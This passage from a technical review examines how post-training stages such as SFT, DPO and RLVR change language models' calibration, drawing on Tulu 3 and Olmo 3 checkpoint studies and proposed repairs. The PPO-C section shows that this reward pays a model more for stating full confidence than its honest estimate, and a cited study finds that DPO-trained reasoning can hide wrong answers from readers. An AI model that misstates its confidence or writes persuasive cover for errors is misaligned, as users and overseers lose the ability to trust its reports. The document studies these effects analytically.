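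DPO can also produce better calibration than SFT if the preference pairs are about confidence. *LoVeC* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to state its confidence in long answers, using GPT-4o to check the facts and label the pairs. The starting model and the SFT version were both severely overconfident, while the DPO version was better calibrated. Calibration therefore depends on what the pairs compare as well as on the training loss.

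### SFT after reinforcement learning

Because ECE was low after SFT, Xie and colleagues recommend a short stage of SFT after reinforcement learning to correct overconfidence. They claim that GRPO is the last stage of training for the Qwen3 models, and that their SFT version therefore shows this correction working. That training history is uncertain. *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes training the smaller models mainly by distillation, which means imitating the output probabilities of a larger model. Xie and colleagues used a version released later, and Qwen's model card for it lists the training stage only as "Pretraining & Post-training". The starting model was clearly overconfident, whatever the cause, and SFT clearly fixed that on these tasks. But Xie and colleagues didn't apply SFT to their own GRPO or DPO versions, which would have tested the correction on overconfidence with a known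 cause.

The source of the training answers matters a great deal. When the model imitated the original worked solutions in GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% because their style was so different from its own. Self-distillation avoids this mismatch by training the model on its own sampled solutions that reach the right final answer. This method raised accuracy on GSM8K to 94.6%, but lowered it slightly on TriviaQA, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

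This test favored the SFT repair because its questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training data, and because SFT trained the model directly on the labels and yes/no judgments whose probabilities later served as confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues give some evidence that the benefit carries over to similar tasks. After SFT on one dataset, their models had a lower ECE than the GRPO versions on a second dataset of the same type in all six comparisons. The margin ranged from 0.083 for the smallest model on safety judgments to 0.006 for the largest model on multiple-choice questions. Neither study tested SFT as a repair on long mathematical reasoning.

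Asking a model to judge its own answers can also make it more overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this as a basic cause of miscalibration in instruction-tuned models. Some of the starting model's overconfidence on the three open-answer tasks may therefore come from Xie and colleagues asking it to judge its own answers. SFT on yes/no judgments would correct that part too.

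A further experiment tested whether the repair helps a model decide when to look things up. The model answered TriviaQA questions and looked up documents only if its confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because almost no answers had a confidence in between. With the SFT version, the share rose from 2% to 84%, and a threshold of 0.7 gave 18.75 of the 19.75 percentage points that looking everything up would have added. When both versions looked up about a fifth of the questions, the gains were similar (8.3 points for the SFT version and 7.9 for the starting model), so the main benefit of SFT here was that the threshold could control how often the model looked things up.

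### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

All of these measurements take one confidence score per answer. A model that reasons at length has a next-token distribution at every step, and the usefulness of that distribution can change along the way. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The SFT version imitated correct solutions by a stronger model. The RL version used GRPO with a correctness reward. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token. The feedback in all three came from an automatic check or a stronger model, not from human preferences.

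Li and colleagues measure confidence by how concentrated the next-token distribution is. Their score is the average negative log-probability of the 20 likeliest tokens, which is high when one token has nearly all the probability and the other 19 have tiny amounts. Because the score isn't a probability, it can't be compared with accuracy to calculate expected calibration error (ECE). Although they write about calibration throughout, they tested only whether the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

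One test used the score for the first token, before any reasoning, to predict whether a majority vote over many attempts would solve the problem. AUROC averaged 0.644 after on-policy distillation, 0.594 for the starting model, 0.526 after SFT and 0.320 after RL. The RL version was below 0.5 on all four test sets, so it tended to be more confident at the outset on problems it went on to fail. Its score is misleading at face value, but because it is consistently backwards, reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.680, the best of the four.

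The SFT version's confidence score was the most useful for stopping bad attempts early during reasoning. On AIME 2024, stopping its low-confidence attempts until only 30% of the tokens remained raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. The RL version gained less and became less reliable when Li and colleagues stopped attempts more aggressively.

The order changed again for finished solutions. Li and colleagues took 256 attempts per problem and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among the 10% with the highest average confidence.

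| Version | Majority vote, all attempts | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL (GRPO) | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Only the RL version gained much from the confidence filter. The distilled version became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones later in its reasoning, so the filter kept the wrong attempts. Measuring the RL version's confidence over only the last 40% of each solution raised its best result slightly further, to 63.5%.

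The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction, because the average gives equal weight to four test sets, and two of them are AIME exams with 30 problems each. The RL version gained 6.7 and 11.4 points on those exams, which is about five extra problems out of 60, though Li and colleagues averaged over five runs. On the 500-problem set, the gain was 3.5 points.

The finding also conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues, who saw their score become steadily worse under GRPO at ranking right responses above wrong ones to the same question. Their score was average log-probability instead of concentration, and their model was a Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics. Either difference could explain the conflict, and neither study tests the other's score.

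### Good ranking with bad levels

A model can be overconfident after RL and still rank its attempts usefully, because choosing the most confident attempts depends only on their order. If its right attempts all have a confidence of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.97, the filter picks the right attempts first, but a system that calls in a human when confidence drops below 0.9 never calls one in.

Conversely, training can bring confidence levels closer to accuracy while making confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate stated confidence improved ECE and the Brier score but lowered AUROC. The models tried only a few different confidence values for each question. SFT on confidence before reinforcement learning doubled the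 number of values they tried and made all three metrics markedly better than without it.

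## Do the losses add up when a model goes through both kinds of training?

When a correctness reward follows preference feedback, the second stage of training could worsen the model's calibration as much as it would have on its own. It could worsen it more, by amplifying overconfidence from the first stage. Or it could worsen it only a little, because a model that already gives 98% confidence to almost everything can hardly become more confident.

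What counts as "as much" depends on the scale. The exponential tilt gives a useful baseline. If the penalty in the second stage applies to distance from the model that the first stage produced, the two tilts combine into

$$\pi_2(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{r_1(y)/\beta_1 \,+\, r_2(y)/\beta_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards in the two stages and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the penalties. Each stage multiplies the odds between two answers, so the logarithms of the odds add up and the order of the stages makes no difference. A single stage that trained on both rewards together, suitably weighted, would end in the same place.

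Sharpening by a power behaves differently. Squaring the odds doubles the log-odds, so a second squaring moves them twice as far as the first. The table shows a model's confidence in the likelier of two answers under both assumptions.

| What each stage does | Before | After one stage | After two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the odds by 4 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| Multiplies the odds by 4 | 90% | 97% | 99% |
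| Squares the odds | 60% | 69% | 84% |

In the first row, confidence rises by 26 points and then by 10, although both stages do the same thing. A researcher who counts answers with confidence above 95% would blame the second stage for this answer and the first stage for the answer in the second row.

### One model family, measured after every stage

The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who followed a Llama-3.1-8B family, Tulu 3, from base model to RLVR. The Allen Institute for AI developed Tulu 3 and published the weights after each stage. The test set had 22,267 factual questions, 9,758 from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, a set built from Wikidata that includes many obscure people, places and works.

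For each question, they compared the model's most likely answer with a list of accepted names and computed token-probability confidence with the $T$-th root. They counted a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if this confidence was at least 0.95. They also measured the entropy and margin of the answer's first token. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores before the model converts them into probabilities, which equals the log-odds between the two most likely tokens.

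| Stage | High-confidence errors | Ratio to previous stage | Right answers above 0.95 (share of all questions) | Errors among all answers above 0.95 | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | | 6.5% | 4% | 3.625 | 1.256 |
| SFT | 258 | 4.1 | 13.3% | 8% | 2.818 | 1.465 |
| DPO | 621 | 2.4 | 21.3% | 12% | 2.150 | 1.776 |
| RLVR | 852 | 1.4 | 24.6% | 13% | 1.936 | 2.024 |

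High-confidence errors increased at every stage. RLVR had the smallest proportional increase (37%), but it added 231 errors, more than SFT (195) and fewer than DPO (363). About half of the RLVR increase came from 18% more answers passing the confidence threshold, and the rest came from a 16% higher error rate among those answers.

The additional confident answers also became less accurate with each stage. After SFT, 7.6% more of the questions had an answer above the threshold, and about 12% of that net gain consisted of errors. The error share was 17% for DPO and 24% for RLVR. I would expect this if each stage raised confidence in all answers, since the answers the model knows best would cross the threshold first.

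RLVR reduced first-token entropy by 0.21, far less than SFT (0.81) or DPO (0.67), but it had much less entropy left to remove. It widened the first-token margin by 0.25, similar to SFT (0.21) and DPO (0.31). The margin is on the log-odds scale, where the tilt formula predicts that the stages' effects simply add.

### What the 0.95 threshold measures

The threshold applies to the average probability per token. A three-token answer with an average of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86, so the model has a 14% chance of writing something else. If all the confident answers were exactly at the threshold, an error share of 13% would be close to perfect calibration. Most will be above it, so the RLVR model is probably somewhat overconfident, but the error share doesn't show by how much. Huang and colleagues don't report accuracy or ECE for the four Tulu checkpoints.

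One of the paper's own tests suggests how loose the threshold can be. The test used 1,000 high-confidence errors from the post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, and sampled ten new answers to each question. At a temperature of 1, samples follow the model's probabilities, so a three-token answer above the threshold should recur at least 86% of the time. The same wrong answer recurred 44% of the time for Mistral and 50% for Qwen. Answers at the threshold would have to be about 14 to 16 tokens long to recur at those rates. Either many answers were much longer than a name, or the two sets of measurements are inconsistent.

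Answer length also affects the comparison between stages. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.87 and the later ones are nearly certain. A two-token answer then averages 0.93 and a three-token answer 0.955, which puts the longer answer above the threshold even though the model is no more confident. Answers averaged about 2.5 tokens for the base model and 3.0 to 3.5 for the three later checkpoints, so part of the fourfold jump at SFT may come from longer answers. The increases at DPO and RLVR are less likely to come from length, which barely changed after SFT.

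In a second family, which has no RLVR stage, the counts of high-confidence errors can't be used to compare the stages because answer length changed too much. Huang and colleagues followed Mistral-7B through SFT and DPO to Zephyr, a chat model. Wrong answers grew from 3 tokens to 13 after SFT and 41 after DPO, while high-confidence errors fell from 186 to 13 and then rose to 655. First-token entropy fell at both steps, and Huang and colleagues present it as a measure that length can't distort. But when a model answers in full sentences, its first token is often "The", which reflects its style more than its knowledge.

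The errors themselves are real. Two annotators checked 500 high-confidence errors from five post-trained models and judged 493 of them to be plainly false.

### How much comes from the chat template?

Post-trained models normally receive a question inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's message from the reply, while base models receive plain text. To test whether the template causes the confident errors, Huang and colleagues ran three other model pairs on the same questions. The table shows the number of high-confidence errors.

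| Model | Base model, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as their base models. The researchers conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the effect. If the effects are compared as ratios, this conclusion holds for Mistral and Qwen, but for Llama the weights and the template each multiply the errors by about 6. The conclusion is harder to defend if the effects are compared by number of errors, because dropping the template removed 47% of the high-confidence errors for Mistral, 59% for Qwen and 83% for Llama.

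The prompts also complicate this comparison. Huang and colleagues describe the plain prompts for the two kinds of model as identical, but the ones they print differ. The base model's prompt includes two example questions with answers and an instruction to reply with only the name, while the post-trained model's prompt contains just the question. They also didn't run this test on the Tulu checkpoints, so nobody knows how much of the rise from 621 to 852 depends on the template.

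### Tables that disagree

Some of the paper's figures for the same model and questions contradict each other. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B makes 38 high-confidence errors in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown by dataset and 63 in the stage-by-stage test. The model always gave its most likely answer, so chance did not cause these differences, but different prompts could have.

The conflict between the accuracy figures matters more. In the main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy falls from 55.3% to 45.6% after post-training. In the breakdown by dataset, it rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA, or from about 39% to 51% overall. The model's extra confidence is partly justified if accuracy rose by 12 points, but not at all if it fell by 10. In all versions, high-confidence errors are rare before post-training and much more common afterwards, so that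 finding seems safe. The exact ratios for each stage are less certain until someone repeats the measurement with the published checkpoints.

### What the RLVR stage trained on

*Tulu 3* (2024) lists the 29,946 prompts in the RLVR stage: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check. None is a trivia question, so the stage never rewarded or penalised the kind of factual answer that Huang and colleagues tested. The rise in confident errors must therefore have spread from training on other tasks.

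That fits the idea that sharpening is a general tendency, but the change may also come from better instruction following. RLVR rewarded exact compliance with instructions on half its prompts, and in the trivia test, post-trained models were told to reply with only the name. A model that follows this instruction more reliably has fewer ways to begin its answer, so its first-token entropy falls and its per-token average rises even if it is no surer of the fact. Grouping sampled answers by meaning would separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues didn't do this for the Tulu checkpoints.

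The size of the RLVR effect also depends on when the developers stopped training. A right answer earned 10 points, and the penalty $\beta$ for the 8B model was 0.05, so the tilt formula would multiply the odds of a right response by $e^{200}$. A penalty that weak puts no practical limit on how far training can shift the model. The developers compared checkpoints and released one from before the end of the run, so a longer run might have produced a different count.

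The developers ran a version of the missing comparison, using RLVR on GSM8K to train both a DPO checkpoint and the weaker SFT checkpoint that came before it. Both runs reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model moved further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. This suggests that DPO had already made some of the changes RLVR would make, so RLVR would have a smaller effect after DPO than without it. But KL divergence measures all changes to the responses, including style, and the developers didn't measure calibration.

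They also tried mixing the two kinds of feedback in one stage by adding a reward model's score to the correctness reward. On GSM8K, the mixture did worse than the correctness reward alone and made average benchmark scores noisier. Under the tilt formula, training on both kinds of feedback at once can reach the same end point as training on one after the other, but the experiment has no calibration figures, so it can't confirm that this holds for confidence.

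### Can readers still spot the errors?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) also studied Tulu checkpoints in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asking whether a model's written reasoning helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Three language models acted as readers, each judging an answer first without the reasoning and then with it. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was right, and measured how often the second judgment was correct in each group.

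The most relevant group holds wrong answers that a reader accepted at first. The score is the share that the reader rejects after seeing the reasoning, so a low score means the reasoning hides the mistake. These are the results for Tulu 3.1, a later release than the model Huang and colleagues tested, on 200 GSM8K questions:

| Stage | Accuracy | Initially accepted errors that readers then caught |
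|---|---|---|
| Base | 32% | 70% |
| SFT | 66% | 72% |
| DPO | 82% | 60% |
| Final model | 88% | 66% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes all responses more fluent, which removes cues that would have exposed the wrong ones. They made eight comparisons, testing two model families on four question sets. The score fell after DPO in six of them, by 4 points on average across all eight. At the last stage, which is RLVR in the Tulu recipe, it rose in six, by 3 points on average, nearly offsetting the loss from DPO.

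These differences are small for the sample size. At 88% accuracy on 200 questions, the model gets only about 24 wrong, and only some of those fall in this group. The paper also reports two GSM8K scores for the final Tulu model at the same accuracy, 51% in its comparison across models and 66% in its comparison across stages. This 15-point gap is larger than any change between the stages after the base model. The mix of questions answered wrongly also shifts, because a more accurate model gets only the harder ones wrong, and errors on hard questions may be harder to spot however the model writes.

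The method has some support from a human check, in which the language models agreed moderately well with 19 undergraduates who judged a sample of competition problems with the reasoning (Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). But the study measures how persuasive the reasoning is, and a model can write convincing reasoning for a wrong answer while still having low sampled confidence in it.

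### What Olmo 3 adds

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three post-training routes for the 7-billion-parameter models in Olmo 3, a newer family from the same institute. The Think version went through SFT on 2.3 million worked answers from two teacher models, then DPO and RLVR. The Instruct version started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and went through more SFT on examples from a wider range of sources, then DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to RL.

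They drew 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning, using a model that turns text into vectors. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed 23 points of diversity when SFT had left 62%, and 4 points when SFT had left 38%. This supports the third possibility, in which an earlier stage leaves little for a later one to remove. The two routes ended at almost the same level, as if there were a floor. The comparison is flawed because the preference data also differed between the two versions, but Karouzos and colleagues think the state of the model after SFT mattered more.

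The RL-Zero models may show only a small loss because their training was weak, so their result doesn't establish that RL alone does little harm. They got 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions right, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On GSM8K, the Instruct version's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity, compared with an average of 5% over all tasks. RL may therefore narrow the range of answers mostly on the kind of question it rewards, in which case a trivia test would understate its effect on mathematics.

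Diversity and sampled confidence overlap but are not the same. Sixteen outputs that all give "17" have low diversity and a sampled confidence of 1, but two summaries can differ in meaning without either being wrong. The overlap can do harm on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where a majority vote over 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer for every model.

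Other measurements on Olmo 3 don't show losses accumulating. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well models distinguish coherent descriptions of a source's methods from incoherent ones. The score was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and 0.61 for two versions trained with RLVR. The paper calls this a steady improvement, although the score dips at DPO. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. The probes made fewer errors on the post-trained checkpoints than on the base model, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. Post-training seems to leave at least this information about truth inside the model, even where the model's confidence no longer reflects it.

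### The comparison nobody has made

To measure whether one stage changes the effect of the other, a researcher needs four models that start from the same SFT checkpoint: one with no further training, one with preference training, one with correctness training and one with both. If $C$ is a measure of miscalibration, the interaction is

$$I = (C_{\text{both}} - C_{\text{preference}}) - (C_{\text{correctness}} - C_{\text{neither}})$$

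A positive $I$ means correctness training does more harm after preference training than without it, and a negative $I$ means it does less. Huang and colleagues' Tulu results include three of the four error counts needed to calculate $I$: 258 with neither kind of training, 621 with preference training only, and 852 with both. They don't include a count for a model trained with RLVR but not DPO.

Researchers need to choose a scale for comparing errors before they train a model with both DPO and RLVR. If that model made 354 errors, RLVR would multiply errors by 1.37 with or without DPO. If it made 489, RLVR would add 231 errors with or without DPO. If it made 420, RLVR would add fewer errors after DPO than without it (162 against 231) but multiply them by more (1.63 against 1.37), so two researchers could report opposite conclusions from the same data. Log-odds are the best choice for the main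 analysis because the tilt formula predicts no interaction on that scale.

A fifth model should go through the stages in reverse, with RLVR first and DPO second. The order can matter because training stops before it reaches the optimum, where in theory the order would make no difference. If DPO has already removed the unusual answers, RLVR can't reward them. The last stage can also undo earlier damage, as SFT did for an already post-trained model in *Know When You're Wrong*. A sixth model could train on both rewards at once.

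Some RLVR runs should train on mathematics and others on factual questions with checkable answers, and every model should be tested on both subjects to show whether confidence spreads from the rewarded task to others. Every model should get the same prompts, with and without its chat template. The researchers should measure confidence in all three ways, grouping sampled answers by meaning, and report accuracy and average confidence alongside ECE, AUROC and the Brier score. For models that reason at length, they should measure confidence both before and after the reasoning, because Li and colleagues found that the ranking of training methods changes between those points.

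More than 22,000 test questions would be enough to detect the difference between 621 and 852 errors, which is about six times what chance in the choice of questions would produce. Variation between training runs is the bigger unknown, because nobody has repeated these stages with different random seeds and measured calibration each time. Three runs per model would give a first estimate of that variation.

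The experiment would take modest compute by the standards of the field. According to *Tulu 3*, DPO for the 8B model took 10 hours on eight GPUs and RLVR took 65. The first five models need four runs (DPO and RLVR, each from the SFT checkpoint and after the other), which would take about 150 hours on eight GPUs, or 1,200 GPU-hours. Three repeats would take 3,600 GPU-hours, not counting the extra runs on factual questions. A rough first answer would need only one 65-hour run, because the other three checkpoints it requires are public.

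Saving intermediate checkpoints would show how the effect grows with the amount of training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) did this for another purpose, with 13 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one for every 200 steps of RLVR. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems at every checkpoint, and 256 at five of the checkpoints. Grouping those samples by final answer would give sampled confidence at every checkpoint without further sampling.

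## Do repairs made for preference training work with correctness rewards?

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop preference training from making models overconfident. Each changes one part of the process: the reward model, the reward itself, the DPO loss, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, or the finished model. Training with correctness rewards (RLVR) has only some of these parts. The papers that propose these repairs don't test them with correctness rewards, so we can only infer how well they would work there.

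### Retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues designed their first repair, PPO-M, to remove the reward model's bias towards high confidence scores. They collected pairs of chosen and rejected responses and kept the pairs in which one response was clearly better. They then gave every response a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy, as in their RewardBench test, and continued training an existing reward model with the loss

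$$L = -\ln \sigma\bigl(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\bigr) - \ln \sigma\bigl(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ and $l$ are the high and low confidence scores. The first term is small when the confident copy of the chosen response $y_c$ gets a higher reward than the unsure copy, and the second is small when the unsure copy of the rejected response $y_r$ gets a higher reward than the confident one. After this training, the reward model for Llama3-8B usually gave the unsure copy of a rejected response the higher reward, and its choices between responses without confidence scores hardly changed.

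If responses of a certain kind are chosen in 70% of their pairs, the loss is lowest when the confident copy's reward is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A language model trained on these rewards therefore gets the most reward by stating high confidence. For responses chosen in 30% of their pairs, it gets the most by stating low confidence. The confidence scores within each range were random, and none fell between 4 and 6, so the training data would not teach a model to state 70% for one answer and 95% for another.

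RLVR has no reward model to retrain, but a developer could still reuse the four-copy design by labelling answers as right or wrong with an automatic check and training on the pairs directly. Leng and colleagues' DPO version of the repair allows this by adding the same two terms to the ordinary DPO loss.

With right-or-wrong labels, the result would depend on the penalty $\beta$. If answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time, the optimum multiplies the odds of a high score by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 4,800 at $\beta = 0.1$, so the model would state high confidence almost every time. Its stated confidence would jump from low to high as accuracy passed 50%, as Xie and colleagues found in yes/no judgments. In *LoVeC*, DPO on confidence pairs improved calibration, which is somewhat encouraging, but the judge was GPT-4o and the starting model hadn't been through RLVR.

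### A reward that depends on stated confidence

PPO-C, the second repair, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during PPO. When a prompt asks for a confidence score, the training code removes the score from the response, has the reward model grade what remains, and then calculates

$$r' = r + w\,(r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. High confidence raises the reward of an above-average response and lowers the reward of a below-average one. If the model states no confidence, $s$ is set to 0.5 and the reward doesn't change.

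This formula needs only a number for the quality of the answer, so it could also use the 1 or 0 from an automatic check. Suppose a model has recently been right 60% of the time, so $\bar r$ is 0.6, and its answer to the current question has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
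| 0.7 | 1.16 | −0.24 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1.40 | −0.60 | 0.80 |

Reporting the honest confidence, 0.7, earns less than reporting full confidence. This happens because the reward is linear in $s$, so the average reward either always rises or always falls as confidence increases. The best confidence to report is 1 when the chance of being right is above the running average and 0 when it is below. A proper scoring rule avoids this because, as confidence increases, its penalty for being wrong grows faster than its bonus for being right.

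The running average also makes the dividing line depend on the difficulty of the training problems. If a model solves 30% of them, training favors stating full confidence in an answer with a 35% chance of being right. PPO-M's loss puts the line at 50% regardless of the model's accuracy.

The next table shows what a model would gain by following this incentive. The questions are split equally among those the model has a 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% chance of getting right.

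| Behaviour | Average PPO-C reward | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states full confidence | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| States 1 above the running average and 0 below it | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| States the true chance | 0.70 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

PPO-C gives the highest reward to a model that sorts its answers into sure and unsure. This improves on a model that is always sure, and it could be enough for a system that passes every unsure answer to a human, but the confidence numbers the model states wouldn't be probabilities.

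If $\bar r$ matches the true average, the adjustment averaged over many questions equals $w$ times the covariance between reward and stated confidence. This is zero for any constant level of confidence, so a model that always writes 10 out of 10 has no incentive to always write 5 instead. PPO-C rewards stating more confidence in better answers than in worse ones, but it does not reward getting the overall level right.

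A correctness check would remove one weakness of the original version of PPO-C, which compares every reward with a single running average. The usual loss for reward models compares only responses to the same prompt, so a score of 2 may be good for one prompt and poor for another. A correctness check gives 1 for a right answer to any question.

The formula would also let GRPO learn from questions where every attempt fails, for which ordinary GRPO doesn't update the model. With a running average of 0.6, PPO-C gives a wrong answer a reward of 0.6 at zero confidence and −0.6 at full confidence, so training would favour the less confident attempts.

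The drawback is a weaker incentive to solve hard problems. With $w = 2$, an answer with zero stated confidence earns $\bar r$ whether it is right or wrong (first row of the first table). With $w = 1$, a right answer at zero confidence would still earn 0.5 more than a wrong one. There seems to be no reason to tune $w$ for preference training, where the reward model's scores have no fixed scale, but the choice would matter with a correctness reward.

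### What the confidence repairs achieved

The table shows averages calculated from Leng and colleagues' results. The PPO rows cover Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six datasets with direct answers, while the DPO rows cover only Mistral-7B on the same datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The PPO and DPO rows are therefore not comparable.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
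| Ordinary PPO | 54.9% | 0.406 | 0.542 |
| PPO-M | 55.1% | 0.351 | 0.536 |
| PPO-C | 54.4% | 0.343 | 0.540 |
| Ordinary DPO | 59.8% | 0.362 | 0.558 |
| More DPO on the new pairs, without confidence scores | 61.1% | 0.283 | 0.575 |
| More DPO on the new pairs, with confidence scores | 60.8% | 0.224 | 0.633 |

PPO-M and PPO-C lowered ECE on every dataset for both models. The largest improvement came from PPO-C on CommonsenseQA, which cut Llama's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046. Accuracy and scores on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability, barely changed.

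Leng and colleagues write that both repairs also raised AUROC, but it rose in 13 of these comparisons and fell in 11. ECE fell because the models lowered their stated confidence across the board, from an average of about 0.95 to at most 0.90. Stated confidence was still little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This pattern is the opposite of what PPO-C's formula rewards. The training was short and only some of its prompts asked for a confidence score, so the models may have been far from the optimum. Responses to the confidence prompts may also have scored below the running average, which covers all prompts. That would push confidence down on every answer.

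The DPO version improved the ranking, with a higher AUROC than ordinary DPO in all 12 comparisons. But continuing DPO on the new pairs without confidence scores produced over half of the same reduction in ECE. The researchers don't explain why more preference data helped, and the result doesn't fit a simple account in which DPO always makes models more overconfident. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the DPO version had a higher ECE than training without scores, both with and without reasoning.

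All three repairs act on stated confidence. In RLVR, they would address the problem Ma and colleagues saw after GRPO, when the AUROC of stated confidence fell close to 0.5, meaning that it barely ranked correct answers above wrong ones. There is no direct reason to expect the repairs to improve the calibration of the model's token probabilities or of the share of its samples that agree.

### A cap on DPO's margin

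A wider margin $m$ always lowers DPO's loss, so Huang and colleagues cap the margin. Their loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\bigl(\min(\beta m,\; M)\bigr), \qquad M = M_0\, \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

Once $\beta m$ passes the cap $M$, the loss is constant and the pair no longer affects training. $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's first token, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are settings. The cap is meant to be lower where the starting model was unsure, so that a preference about an unfamiliar fact doesn't make the model certain of it.

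In practice the entropy makes little difference. For a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, $\ln |V|$ is 10.4. With the main settings ($M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$), the cap is 3.8 at zero entropy and about 3.5 at an entropy of 0.9, which is typical of the Mistral model being trained. In a pilot on 2,000 questions with other settings, ordinary DPO produced 153 high-confidence errors, a fixed cap 142, and the default entropy-dependent cap 138. The difference of four errors between the two caps is too small to show that the entropy term helps.

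The main experiment trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on general chat preferences for ten epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on the 22,267 trivia questions.

| Epoch | High-confidence errors, ordinary DPO | High-confidence errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
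| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The headline result, 35.3% fewer high-confidence errors, comes from epoch 8, where the gap was widest. After one epoch, the reduction was 2.4%. The capped model's better accuracy explains only a small part of the 35.3%, since it made just 7% fewer errors overall.

The formula predicts this pattern. At $\beta m = 3.8$, the slope of ordinary DPO's loss is only about 4% of its starting value, so the cap removes a weak pressure that matters only when training continues for a long time. The cap also allows a large change in the odds. At $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta m$ reaches 3.8 when $m$ is 38, and training has then multiplied the odds by $e^{38}$.

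In a short run, a stronger penalty works nearly as well as the cap. After one epoch with $\beta = 0.2$, ordinary DPO produced 1,595 high-confidence errors, against 1,593 with the cap. With $\beta = 0.05$, it produced 1,701, against 1,599 with the cap. The cap spares a developer from having to choose $\beta$ carefully or stop training at the right moment. On Qwen3-8B, where ordinary DPO didn't inflate the margin, the cap made no real difference.

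It is unclear whether the cap stopped calibration from getting worse. In the main results, the capped model's ECE rose from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten, while ordinary DPO's rose from 0.282 to 0.410. But in the paper's appendix, a one-epoch capped model with the same 1,591 errors has an ECE of 0.362. If that figure is right, the capped model's ECE hardly changed over the next nine epochs.

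### Does a cap have a counterpart in RLVR?

Huang and colleagues suggest extending their cap to other kinds of post-training, but they tested it only in DPO. Policy-gradient training already has a similar limit when it includes a KL penalty. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the exponential tilt raises the log-odds of a right response by at most $1/\beta$, so $\beta = 0.26$ would limit the increase to about 3.8. Developers often allow much larger increases. Tulu 3's settings permit 200, and some RLVR methods use no penalty.

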